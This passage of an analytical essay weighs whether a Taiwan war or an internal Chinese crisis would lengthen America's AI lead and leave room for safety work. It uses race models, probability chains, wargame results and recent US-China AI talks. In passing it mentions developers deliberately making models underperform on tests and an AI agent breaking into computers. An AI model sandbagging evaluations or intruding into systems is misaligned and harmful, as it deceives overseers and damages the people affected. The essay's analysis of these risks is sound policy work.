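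This calculation is based only on China's age. The government controls a strong police force, and the regions with serious independence movements each have only a small share of the population, so the real figure is probably well below 5%. But a state's age is only weak evidence that it will last. At the end of 1990 the same rule would have given the Soviet Union a 1.4% chance of collapsing in the following year. For China, 1% over the next few years seems defensible, but so do figures several times higher or lower.

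### Would a war come before advanced AI?

*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that a war over Taiwan could come before transformative AI, and that many AI forecasters are wrong to assume the war would be about AI. In one scenario the essay cites, China blockades the island only in 2034, and only because American cyberattacks have damaged its AI programme. But Beijing has wanted Taiwan since 1949, and it is building landing barges and rehearsing with ferries for reasons unrelated to AI. If AI that could transform the balance of power arrives only in the 2030s, there are several years in which a war could start over older disputes, before either government takes such AI seriously.

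The claim about governments looks weaker now than when it was made. The March 2026 threat assessment calls AI a defining technology of the century and describes a Chinese aim to overtake the United States by 2030. Gabbard (2026), then the director of national intelligence, presented the assessment to the Senate in *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI* and said that humans must stay in control of "machines that may threaten to autonomously violate the interests of the American people". China's new five-year plan commits the country to exploring routes to general AI. According to Liu, technological competition was on the agenda when Xi visited Washington in September 2026, and Taiwan was not among the top items.

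Either government can take an official interest in AI and still treat it as one important industry among several, without expecting machines to outperform people at most work within a few years. But both would now have given AI some thought before entering a war. If fighting broke out in 2028, both would already regard AI laboratories and chip factories as strategic assets, even if the dispute was about sovereignty.

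The essay's claim that war could come before advanced AI *arrives* holds up better. How likely war is to come first depends on when advanced AI arrives, which nobody knows. The essay notes that some of the forecasters behind *AI 2027* have moved their median dates into the 2030s, although their models still give a substantial chance of an earlier arrival. To see how much the date matters, suppose a war has a 20% chance of starting in the three years from January 2027, or about 7% a year, and that the annual risk stays the same after that.

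| Advanced AI arrives at the end of | Chance that war starts first | Chance that war starts at least a year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 14% | 7% |
| 2032 | 36% | 31% |
| 2044 | 74% | 72% |

The last column is the better guide to whether a war would come in time to matter, because Chinese laboratories wouldn't slow down at once. They could keep using the chips they had, and the full effect of the invasion of Ukraine took about three years to appear in Russian models. If advanced AI arrives by 2028, a Chinese blunder would most likely come too late. If advanced AI takes until the 2040s, a war is likely to come first on these assumptions, but China would have many years to recover.

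The risk won't be constant. It is probably lower in 2027 than in 2028 or 2029, because of the party congress and Taiwan's election, so if advanced AI arrives early, it is even more likely to come before a war.

War and AI progress also affect each other. A war that stopped Taiwan's chip factories would delay advanced AI everywhere, so even a war that began only months before advanced AI was expected could matter. Rapid American progress could make Beijing more willing to fight, because Chinese leaders would have a new reason to act soon if they thought a rival was about to gain a permanent advantage.

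### Multiplying the chain

A Taiwan war would extend the American lead only if it happened in the relevant years, ended badly for China, and slowed Chinese AI research more than American research. The table multiplies illustrative probabilities of these three steps for the years up to 2030. Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

| Case | Conflict | Bad outcome for China | Relative slowdown | All three |
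|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3% |
| Central | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 4% |
| High | 0.37 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 18% |

The high value for conflict is Manifold's old figure for an invasion before 2030. The central value of 20% is below the 30% that market prices imply, because those prices may be too high and American officials have become less worried about 2027. Including blockades would raise the estimate, so 20% is a compromise.

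The high result is about 60 times the low one, and the largest part of that spread comes from the chance of conflict. But the chance of a relative slowdown is the least known. Traders, intelligence analysts and military planners have studied whether China will attack and whether it would win, but hardly anyone has studied which country's AI research would suffer more. The evidence on that is mixed. American developers depend more heavily on Taiwan for new chips, while Chinese ones could lose foreign investors and access to American models. The central value of 0.4 implies that America is slightly more likely than not to lose at least as much as China. That value should rise if the packaging plants in Arizona open on time.

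The factors also influence one another, since bad information makes both a war and a defeat more likely. Suppose that, in the earlier example, Xi attacks whenever his generals report that the forces are ready. He then attacks with unready forces 5% of the time if the generals are mostly honest (0.5 × 0.1) and 35% of the time if they flatter him (0.5 × 0.7). Anyone who raises the probability of war because Xi is badly informed should therefore raise the probability of defeat as well.

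American intervention has a different effect. It would make a Chinese defeat more likely, but it would also bring more destruction to Taiwan and more disruption to American industry. Suppose that the United States intervenes in half of all wars over Taiwan. When it does, China fails 80% of the time, but a relative slowdown follows only 20% of those failures. When it stays out, China fails 20% of the time, and a relative slowdown follows 60% of those failures. The simple averages are 50% for failure and 40% for slowdown, the same as the central values, and multiplying them gives 20%. The correct figure is

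0.5 × 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 14%.

With a 20% chance of conflict, the final result falls from 4% to 2.8%. The easiest defeats to imagine are those in which America also fights and also loses its chips.

The chain leaves out timing. If there is a one-in-four chance that advanced AI arrives before the slowdown could matter, the central estimate falls from 4% to 3%. The chain also leaves out a domestic collapse of the Chinese state, which would almost certainly cause a relative slowdown. If such a collapse has a 1% chance, it would add nearly one percentage point. That is about a quarter of the central 4% estimate for a war, even though the war is 20 times as likely.

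## Would a weaker Chinese AI programme make AI safer?

A longer American lead makes advanced AI less dangerous only if developers use the lead to take more care. The best-known argument that they would comes from a short mathematical model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In the model, several teams each want to build the first very powerful AI and can go faster by neglecting safety.

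### How a close race lowers safety

Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between zero and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between zero (no precautions) and one (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds the AI first. Its project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. A team doesn't care who wins when *e* is 0, but considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1.

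Suppose that all the teams know one another's capabilities, and that the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can win only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which is then also its chance of success. If it lets the leader win instead, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*). The gamble pays when *s* − Δ is greater than *s*(1 − *e*), or in other words when *s* is greater than Δ/*e*. So the most safety the leader can afford is

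Δ / *e*,

or complete safety if that figure exceeds one.

With a gap of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. If a blunder sets the second team back and widens the gap to 0.3, the chance of disaster falls to 40%. The units are arbitrary, so these percentages aren't forecasts, but they illustrate why a leader with a larger lead might skip fewer safety precautions.

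Having fewer competitors also lowers the risk on average. If *µ* and *e* are both one, the average chance of disaster is 83% with five teams, 75% with three and 67% with two. But how careful the leader is depends only on its gap to second place, so losing a team known to be third would not make the leader more careful.

### Is China the rival that matters?

In June 2026 two American models led the Epoch Capabilities Index, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro with a score of 161.3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 with 161.0. The best Chinese model in Epoch AI's table, Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, scored 153.2 and also ranked behind models from Google and Meta.

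American developers keep overtaking one another. GPT-4 led the index for about a year, but the lead has changed 17 times since Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. The median model led for about seven weeks. Epoch AI found that every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States, so Chinese companies played no part in these changes. The count somewhat exaggerates the rivalry because it includes changes between models from the same company, as when GPT-5.5 Pro overtook OpenAI's own GPT-5.4 Pro in April 2026.

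Taken literally, the race model therefore implies that a blunder in Beijing wouldn't make OpenAI or Anthropic any safer. But in the model all teams dislike one another equally, and Armstrong and colleagues mention unequal enmity as a possible refinement. With that change, each rival limits the leader's safety to the rival's distance behind the leader divided by the rival's enmity, and the leader has to stay within the lowest of these limits.

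Suppose an American rival is 0.05 behind the leader with an enmity of 0.1, and a Chinese rival is 0.3 behind with an enmity of 0.9. The American rival limits the leader's safety to 0.5 and the Chinese rival limits it to 0.33, so the Chinese limit applies even though China is in third place. A blunder that pushed China back to 0.45 behind would raise the leader's safety to 0.5. Further Chinese losses would not raise it any more, because the American limit would still apply.

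China's gap on Epoch's index in June 2026 was more than 25 times the gap between OpenAI and Anthropic, so this would apply only if China's enmity exceeded theirs by the same factor. That is only a rough guide, because index points aren't the model's units and the two American scores are statistically tied.

A crisis in China seems more likely to make American developers careful through politics than by their own choice. No developer wants to slow down alone, but Congress could require all of them to slow down together. A visible crisis in China would weaken the common objection that such a law would let China take the lead.

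### What would safety cost?

American developers might already be able to afford much safety work. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, the blogger Scott Alexander considers laws such as California's SB 53, which mainly require the largest developers to publish safety policies, test for dangerous abilities and protect whistleblowers. He estimates the annual budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that run similar tests, at $5 million and $15 million. He supposes that a company would pay $25 million for such work, while training a next-generation model would cost at least $25 billion.

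People at AI laboratories told Alexander that delay and complexity would raise the total cost of the rules to about 1% of training costs. He adds another 1% for possible later rules, such as outside audits. An American developer that could have trained a model 10 times as large as China's best could then train one 9.8 times as large. Alexander equates a tenfold advantage in compute with a lead of one to two years, and by that measure the rules would shorten the lead by three to six days.

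The essayist Rohit Krishnan, in *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, replies that compliance slows a company by much more than its direct cost suggests. About 2,000 of Facebook's 80,000 employees, or 2.5%, work in its legal department, but he thinks the department slows the company by far more than 2.5%. He adds that rules tend to accumulate, and that talented young researchers may avoid companies with too many of them.

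Krishnan thinks that whether safety rules would make the United States lose the race depends on how fast AI improves, how hard it is to make AI do what people intend, how many developers are near the front, how much the rules slow them and how quickly China catches up. A six-month delay might be fine if the United States has a lasting advantage in compute, but every month could matter if the race is close and AI systems soon start improving themselves.

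Neither writer measured how much rules slow research. If rules slowed it by 10%, American developers would lose 1.2 months a year, and a seven-month lead would last almost six years. If rules slowed it by half, the lead would last 14 months. Extra time from a Chinese crisis would therefore add little to the time developers already have for tests and disclosure. The extra time would be more useful for a long pause, but Alexander notes that most people who want a pause want China to join it, and a crisis could make that harder to arrange.

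### Would anyone use the extra time?

The pseudonymous writer Gwern, in *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, asks what the United States would do if it built human-level AI a year or two before China. China would then know it was possible and start a crash programme. The United States could sabotage that programme, share the technology, or enjoy rapid growth until China caught up. Gwern thinks that people who favour racing should name their plan and explain why a government would follow it when easier options were available.

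People who hope a weaker Chinese programme would give others more time also need a plan for using that time. A developer could use an extra year to finish safety tests or improve security, and a government could use it to negotiate an agreement. Without such a plan, the developer would probably spend the year on its next model, especially if another American company were close behind.

Gwern gives a discouraging historical example. The Manhattan Project began as a race against Germany, but the United States carried on after it became clear that neither Germany nor Japan had a serious rival project. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left because the original reason no longer applied, and hardly anyone followed him. The war with Japan makes the comparison imperfect because it gave the project another purpose, but AI companies also have purposes besides competing with China.

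The current American government doesn't seem inclined to use its lead to develop AI more cautiously. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Trump as saying that America is "leading China, and all others, and will continue to do so". This suggests that he wants to keep the lead, so he would probably welcome a longer one without slowing down.

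Terrorists or criminals can run China's open-weight models without the developer's supervision. In June 2026 Z.ai's open GLM-5.2 scored 152.7 on Epoch's index, while gpt-oss-120b, an open model that OpenAI released in August 2025, scored 140.6. Even without American restraint, a slower Chinese programme would probably delay the spread of dangerous abilities, at least until American companies published stronger models. Existing models would stay in circulation, though, and outside safety researchers would have fewer new ones to study.

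### How a war would change the race

The race formula divides the leader's gap by enmity, so a war makes the leader safer only if the gap grows by a larger proportion than enmity does. If the gap grew by half and enmity doubled, the leader's safety would fall by a quarter.

War would also lead states to treat AI as a matter of national security, with more secrecy, state control and military funding. Secrecy can reduce risk in the model, which is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. With two teams and *µ* and *e* both at one, the chance of disaster under that condition is 50% instead of 67%. But military secrecy usually hides a team's capability only from its rivals, and the average risk can then be higher or lower than when capabilities are public. With two teams, *µ* at one and *e* at 0.5, it is 56% when each team knows only its own capability and 42% when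 capabilities are public.

State control might also help because a government could merge the American developers and stop them racing one another. Merging five teams into two, for example, would reduce the average risk in the model from 83% to 67%. This may be the strongest argument for securitisation, but it assumes that the merged project would be as careful as a private company in the same position. A wartime government might demand results before the project's safety tests were complete.

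Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, add that such a project could threaten American democracy even if its engineers kept the AI under control. A system powerful enough to dominate other countries would give the people who ran it enormous power at home. Secrecy would also leave the public with no say in the project.

Their main argument is that a race could lead to war between states. People who want the United States to race assume that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability at almost everything, would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, perhaps even over countries with nuclear weapons. If China's leaders believed this too, they would see an American project close to success as a threat to their country's survival. They might then attack American data centres and chip factories before the project was complete, using cyberattacks, conventional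 missiles or even small nuclear weapons, hoping to keep the war limited.

Katzke and Futerman identify three conditions under which a state could race without a serious risk of such an attack. Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence would mean, might not know about the project, or might believe they could still win. A Chinese blunder could remove the third condition. If China fell from six months behind to three years behind, it would have less reason to keep working and more reason to disrupt the American project. The same slowdown that gave American developers slack could therefore increase the risk of an attack on them.

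The danger is smaller if Beijing doesn't expect superintelligence soon. Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not yet appear bent on racing to build it. But they warn that unfounded fears of a first strike might still lead states to act too quickly in a crisis, and that a hidden cyberattack could leave one side overconfident about its strength. A defeat that China blamed on American technology could also persuade its leaders to race.

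War would also probably end talks between the United States and China on AI safety. Katzke and Futerman describe the race as a trust dilemma, in which both states would prefer restraint but race because each expects the other to. They think inspections and other ways of checking compliance could solve it, but two countries that had just fought over Taiwan would be very unlikely to let each other inspect their data centres. According to Alexander, China has its own debate about whether it can prioritise safety while still competing with the United States, and a war would strengthen the people who think it can't.

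### Lessons from smaller wars

Kempkey and colleagues describe how smaller wars could lead to great-power war, catastrophic terrorism or a loss of control over AI. They count civil wars and wars between a great power and a weaker opponent as smaller wars, so the term covers a Chinese attack on Taiwan in which the United States stayed out, and a secession crisis that turned into fighting.

The study does not cover a war between the United States and China, so the last column of the table is an inference about which of the study's pathways would still apply in such a war.

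| Pathway in the study | Would it apply to a US-China war? |
|---|---|
| Great powers back opposite sides and come to blows | No, because they would already be fighting |
| False information and changing alliances worsen relations | Partly, because they could widen the war |
| Armies test AI in battle and rivals copy it | Yes, probably more strongly |
| Fighters take their skills to terrorist groups | Partly, depending on who fights |
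| AI helps terrorists plan and coordinate attacks | Only slightly, because this depends more on which AI they can get |
| Time pressure leads armies to deploy unsafe AI | Yes, probably more strongly |
| Weak institutions hand decisions to AI | Only if the war were long or a state began to fail |
| Failures become harder to notice and stop | Yes |

The three pathways to a loss of control (the last three rows) normally require smaller states or armed groups to obtain very capable AI. This condition would matter much less in a war between the United States and China, because they already have the most capable systems.

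These three are also the most speculative, and Kempkey and colleagues don't quantify them. Even the pressure to deploy unsafe AI is uncertain, because soldiers want reliable weapons. That pressure would be strongest if safety measures made a system noticeably slower or weaker in battle.

### An estimate of the added risk

In *Formosa*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, McGuire and Ottinger estimate that an invasion of Taiwan would add about 1.5 percentage points to the risk of a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity by 2100. Specialists in these dangers put the total risk at about 20%, and successful general forecasters at 9%. McGuire, who did the analysis, forecasts wars as a hobby and claims no expertise.

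Nuclear war accounts for 0.9 percentage points of the estimate. McGuire multiplied a 37% chance of an invasion within ten years by a 50% chance of American intervention and a 5% chance that the fighting would turn nuclear. The 37% comes from a forecasting site. His own estimate is 25%, which would reduce the result to 0.6 points. The 5% is his guess. Nuclear powers have accepted defeats without using their nuclear weapons, but an American strike on anti-ship missiles might accidentally destroy Chinese nuclear missiles and escalate the war.

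The other 0.6 points come from lost cooperation on AI and biological weapons. McGuire started from a 10% risk of catastrophe from these two sources, with seven percentage points coming from AI. He assumed that people could prevent 40% of this risk, that 75% of the prevention would require international coordination, and that 65% of that coordination would depend on the United States and China. Cooperation between the two countries could therefore reduce the risk by about two percentage points. He then assumed that an invasion would stop this cooperation for 25 of the following 75 years, destroying a third of its value.

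The two parts don't measure the same thing, because McGuire multiplied the nuclear part by the chance of an invasion but not the AI and biological part. Multiplying both gives a total of about 1.2 points. Without that step, the total is about 3.1 points, which is the increase if an invasion happened.

The higher figure, 3.1 points, is the right comparison for any benefit from slack. If the risk from AI is 7%, a war would have to reduce it by almost half to make up for that. Slack can't do this on the report's central odds, because only a fifth of Taiwan wars both end badly for China and slow its AI research more than America's. Those wars would have to reduce the risk by an average of nearly 16 points each, more than twice the whole risk from AI.

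A war might also make AI safer by delaying it everywhere. Commenters objected that the post ignores chip supply, which might matter more than everything it includes. One suggested that losing Taiwan's factories could delay advanced AI by a couple of years, but that China might have a larger share of the best chips once the industry recovered. In a footnote, McGuire and Ottinger say a long war could set Chinese chipmaking back by a decade and give the West "breathing room", which they call a strange thing to hope for.

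### Does a delay help?

The online story *An "Optimistic" 2027 Timeline*, from April 2025, describes such a delay. It keeps most of the technical assumptions of *AI 2027* but changes the politics. China invades Taiwan in late 2026, the United States stays out, and TSMC's engineers destroy their factory, which will take more than four years to replace. The American president limits how many chips the leading developer may use, while China pools its computers to overtake the United States.

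Progress nearly stops by the end of 2027, even though the best Chinese model has tripled the speed of research. The story ends with activists hoping that two world leaders will sign a treaty limiting new chip factories until researchers have learned to make AI safe. Its author doesn't consider this the most likely future and calls much of it "quite horrific".

Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, replied that the story was plausible but "ends too soon" because it leaves out 2028 and 2029, when the world would find out whether the delay had helped. Another commenter thought that both countries might still reach similarly unsafe systems by 2030, with neither able to stop and reassess.

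Suppose researchers need 24 more months of safety work but advanced AI will arrive in 12. Without a delay, they finish half the work. A two-year delay gives them 36 months, which is enough if they keep working at two thirds of their normal pace. If the war takes away so many people and computers that their pace falls to one third of normal, they finish only half the work, the same as without a delay.

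The end of the delay could be dangerous too. In the story, better methods halve the computing power needed for the same work in 2027. If that happened every year for four years, the existing chips would do the work of 16 times as many. New factories would then add more computing power, so AI could advance suddenly when they opened, just as any wartime controls were ending.

### A quiet crisis at home

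A crisis that stayed inside China would avoid many of these dangers. It wouldn't bring American and Chinese forces into direct combat, and the two governments could keep talking. The table applies the race formula to both kinds of crisis with invented numbers, treating China as the team in second place.

| Case | Gap | Enmity | Leader's safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| No crisis | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
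| Quiet crisis in China | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| War that slows China more | 0.30 | 0.9 | 0.33 |
| War that slows America more | 0.15 | 0.9 | 0.17 |

The quiet crisis is the best of these scenarios because it leaves enmity unchanged, even though it widens the gap less than the first war does. The improvement disappears if the closest rival is another American company, as it was in June 2026. A quiet crisis also wouldn't delay American research, so advanced AI would arrive no later unless American developers chose to slow down. Without a war, the US government might not notice the extra slack, or might not trust it to last.

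The crises that would slow Chinese AI most would probably create other dangers. A collapse of the state, for example, would raise doubts about who controlled China's nuclear weapons. A long leadership struggle, by contrast, might give American developers a few extra months with little added danger. Leaders fighting for their positions might want calm abroad, but they could also find it hard to commit China to an agreement on AI, since their rivals could attack them for any concession to Washington.

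## Should AI risk strategy plan around such an event?

A strategy for reducing AI risk can rely on a Chinese crisis, prepare for one or ignore the possibility. A government that puts off safety rules until China falls behind is relying on a crisis, because its strategy fails without one. Preparing means choosing a strategy that works without a crisis and deciding in advance what to change if one comes. Ignoring the possibility can also be sensible if a crisis is unlikely enough or if nothing done beforehand would help.

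### When does each attitude pay?

The table compares the three in invented units, where higher numbers mean better outcomes for AI safety. The event is a crisis that slows Chinese AI research more than American research, and *p* is its probability.

| Plan | Payoff if the event happens | Payoff if it doesn't | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rely: a plan that works only if the event happens | 10 | 0 | 10*p* |
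| Ignore: a plan that works either way | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Prepare: the same plan with a cheap contingency plan | 7.9 | 5.9 | 5.9 + 2*p* |

The contingency plan subtracts 0.1 units whether or not the event happens and adds 2 units if it does. The plan is worth having if the event's probability, *p*, is above 5% (2*p* > 0.1). Relying on the event is the best choice only if *p* is above about 74% (10*p* > 5.9 + 2*p*).

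The central estimate for a Taiwan war with this result by 2030 was about 4%, and the high estimate was 18%, both far below 74%. At 4%, reliance would have to yield about 150 units to be worthwhile, 25 times as much as the plan that works either way.

The choice between preparing and ignoring is closer, because 4% is just below the threshold at which preparing is worthwhile. But rules for sharing out scarce chips would help in any war over Taiwan, including one that China won or one that hurt American research more than Chinese research. The central estimate of the probability of any such war was 20%, at which the contingency plan returns 0.4 units on average and requires 0.1.

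If the event also does three units of harm, for example by raising the risk of nuclear war, and every plan loses all three, the thresholds don't change, because the differences between the plans stay the same. The thresholds do change if preparation prevents some of the harm. If the contingency plan prevents two of the three units, then when the event happens, preparing for it is worth 6.9, ignoring it is worth 3 and relying on it is worth 7. Preparing is then better than ignoring the event if its probability is above 2.5%, and relying on it is best only above 98%. If preparation prevented slightly more of the harm, relying on the event would never be best.

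### War in the games and the forecasts

The fullest record of people playing through such shocks comes from Intelligence Rising, a role-playing exercise about a race to build advanced AI. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) draw on 43 games that three of them ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Players form four teams, which represent the American government, the Chinese government and two technology companies. In each turn, which represents two years, a team chooses up to two policy actions and divides its research effort among possible AI technologies. Teams choose without knowing the others' choices, and a facilitator determines the results, partly by rolling dice.

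Taiwan often came up in the games but usually didn't decide the outcome, and cyberattacks late in the game were more often decisive. Typically, China blockaded the island or cut off its chip exports, which slowed American companies and made the world less stable but didn't stop AI progress. In around a third of the most recent games, China acted against Taiwan mainly because it needed computing power, and it went on to seize TSMC's factories. This set American companies back a long way, and China sometimes gained by restarting production.

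The games are some evidence that a longer lead would not produce more caution. In almost every game, the facilitator offered the team about to deploy the most advanced AI a chance to delay for safety reasons, and no team took it. Actual executives might be more cautious, since the players were trying to win a game and no real lives were at stake.

These results show what informed people find plausible, but not how often it would happen. The three facilitators also designed the game and helped write the study, and they filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games. Eight games were fully remote, and the others took place in Europe, the United States and Singapore, so the teams playing China mostly reflect how outsiders imagine Beijing. The players also came to think about AI, which may explain why their wars started over computing power, whereas a real one could start over sovereignty.

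*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists about 400 research questions, including how the United States could secure and measure its lead in AI. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to build the means to halt dangerous AI development. They consider an American race for dominance far too dangerous, but include these questions because they think Washington may well attempt it. The questions cover how long America's advantage in computing power would protect its lead, how many chips Chinese factories can make and how much capital Chinese companies have. A crisis in China would change most of the answers, so officials would need regular estimates from before the crisis to see how much had changed.

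Forecasters of AI progress have mostly left out war. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* accepts that forecasters may leave such shocks out of a model, but argues that they should say so clearly and, if the chances are significant, estimate them. It notes that the overall forecasts of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, don't mention a possible conflict.

Doing as the essay asks would take only a few extra numbers. Suppose a forecaster gives advanced AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2032 if there is no war and 30% if there is one, and puts the chance of war at 20%. The combined forecast is

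0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 46%.

Including war barely changes the headline figure, which may be why forecasters leave it out. But including it lets a reader who thinks war is twice as likely calculate a figure of 42%, and lets a government see that it needs a different plan for the scenario in which the figure is 30%.

### Warning signs

Each step from a blunder to a longer American lead would leave different evidence. The signs in the table are suggestions based on earlier cases, and any of them can mislead.

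| Link | Possible sign | Other explanation |
|---|---|---|
| China's leaders make a costly mistake or face a revolt | Mass recall of reservists and requisition of ferries, or a long internet shutdown in one region | A large exercise, or routine repression |
| The crisis absorbs money, people and attention | Delayed chip subsidies, unpaid local salaries, foreign investors selling | An ordinary recession, or anger at wasted subsidies |
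| China's AI research slows | Late models, researchers who stop publishing | A move to secret or military work |
| It slows more than American research | A widening gap on the same tests while American developers still receive chips | Chinese developers holding back their best models |

The last two rows are the hardest to interpret. Barnett and Scher warn that a developer can deliberately make a model do badly on tests, and they suggest tracking whether experts have disappeared from public view. During a war, a Chinese laboratory could go silent because it had run out of chips or because the army had taken it over, and those two possibilities call for opposite responses.

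A warning sign of war can justify modest preparations well before it justifies relying on a slowdown in China's AI research. Suppose China requisitions ferries on a large scale before 80% of invasions, but also in 10% of years without one. If the chance of war is 7% a year, the sign raises it to 38%. That is far above the 5% at which preparation is worthwhile, but only about half the 74% needed to rely on a war. The war would also have to go badly for China and hurt its AI research more than America's.

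### Decisions for the first weeks

If Taiwan's factories stopped, US officials would have to decide who got the finished AI chips. Giving them all to one developer would speed up the leading project. Leaving them to the market would probably favour the companies with the most cash. A plan written beforehand could reserve a share for safety research, since a delay helps only if that research continues. Intel could also check in advance whether its packaging lines can handle processors made in Arizona, but that would cost far more than a written plan. A measure that costs *k* and brings a benefit of *b* if the event happens is worth taking when the event's probability is above *k*/*b*, so an expensive measure needs a much larger benefit.

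Data centres would need protection just as quickly. Barnett and Scher distinguish secret sabotage from open attack, and mention putting a data centre in a bunker as a defence against open attack. Nobody could build a bunker in a few weeks, but developers could decide beforehand who may disconnect a data centre from the internet and where to keep spare copies of a model. Theft deserves as much attention as bombing, since the theft of models or research secrets was among the most common events in Intelligence Rising.

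The hardest decision would be whether to slow down. A developer or government could set a rule in advance, such as using half of any extra lead for safety work. If China fell another three months behind, American developers would devote about six weeks to that work. An outside body would need to measure the lead, because a company in a hurry could claim that its lead hadn't grown.

Congress could also have a law on frontier AI ready. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) notes that the United States might not need a treaty if chip controls and strong security preserved its lead. Its own laws could then govern frontier AI, at least for a short time. A Chinese crisis might create such a period, and drafting the law now would take little work. But if American forces were fighting, Congress might be more willing to remove restrictions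 than to add them.

### What became of the AI dialogue?

In September 2026 President Trump and President Xi agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about dangerous incidents. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said they would take place by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). China calls them the "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue". Its foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, described them as an "important pathway" to AI that benefits everyone and said the United Nations should have a central role in governing the technology (Yeni Şafak, *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*).

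On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen, would advance the dialogue. He also said in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) that he expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release. A week later it was still unclear who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

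The meeting on 19 November produced a principle but few details. Bessent said afterwards that both leaders wanted humans to be involved in any major military decision that uses AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). China's state news agency, Xinhua, similarly reported that Xi had urged the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control (quoted in Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). Trump said that minimal safeguards would be a good thing, but that he and Xi hadn't discussed definitions (Czech news site iDNES.cz, *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*). AsiaOne's account mentions neither a first session of the dialogue nor the opening of the channel, so both may still be largely unimplemented.

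Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on chip sales and rentals, and China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. The Chinese account of the summit still included a promise of more cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. This is mildly encouraging because it shows that the two governments can keep talking during a serious trade dispute, though doing so during a war would be much harder.

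### Keeping the channel open in a crisis

A communication channel helps only if both sides answer it. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after American aircraft shot down a Chinese balloon. Calls on an AI channel could also go unanswered during a clash over Taiwan, when an AI accident would be especially easy to mistake for an attack.

Specialists interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* describe what the two governments still need before they can alert each other to AI incidents. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks each country would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The governments would then have to agree on which incidents are serious enough to share, and would probably need technical staff to run the system. A likely reason to use the channel would be an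 AI agent breaking into computers in either country. Triolo thinks the channel could stay useful in tense periods if it protected sensitive information.

The relationship now depends heavily on two people. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that Trump told Xi there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". A war or a leadership struggle might remove one of them or leave him no time for AI, and Trump's term will end in any case. Named officials who test the line every week would be more likely to keep using it. The two sides could also choose a third country to pass on alerts if they broke off diplomatic relations.

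Chris McGuire, a former American security official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks September's limited results may be close to the most that the relationship allows. He argues that China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder. If he is right, a crisis that ended China's hopes of catching up could make Beijing more interested in an agreement. But it could also leave Beijing with less to offer and more reason to fear what the United States would do with its lead.

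### Agreements between unequal sides

An agreement based on today's balance of power could collapse if either country suddenly became much weaker. For example, a treaty that fixed each side's share of the world's AI chips would need new terms as soon as a war destroyed some of them. A limit on the size of any single training run would still make sense, because it doesn't depend on how many chips each country has.

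Such a limit would restrict the stronger side more. If Chinese developers could no longer carry out a run near the limit, only American ones would have to hold back, and the United States would want something in return. Scher and Thiergart describe a similar case in which the United States has about 80% of the world's AI chips and China threatens war unless American development slows down. The two countries then make a mostly one-sided deal, under which inspectors monitor mainly American data centres. China might also receive older American models or a share of the economic gains. The United States accepts to avoid a war that could turn nuclear, so even a country that is far ahead can have a reason to sign.

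Gruetzemacher and colleagues came to think that an agreement should also protect the independence of both democratic and non-democratic governments. In their games, states falling behind often attacked because they feared permanent domination. A rival's promise not to exploit its lead would therefore matter most to China just after a blunder, but China would also have the least reason to believe the promise then.

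Inspectors could visit data centres and count chips right away, but most of the technical methods that Scher and Thiergart describe need years of development. Counting chips would be far easier before a crisis than during one. A cluster of 5,000 advanced chips uses about as much electricity as 5,500 American homes, which is little enough for a government to hide. If the Chinese state began to break up, inspectors could at least use an existing register to identify missing chips.

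Domestic political change can also end an agreement. Barnett and Scher want any halt to AI development to be more durable than the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which the United States left three years later under a new president. In Intelligence Rising, agreements often weakened when a Republican succeeded a Democrat as US president.

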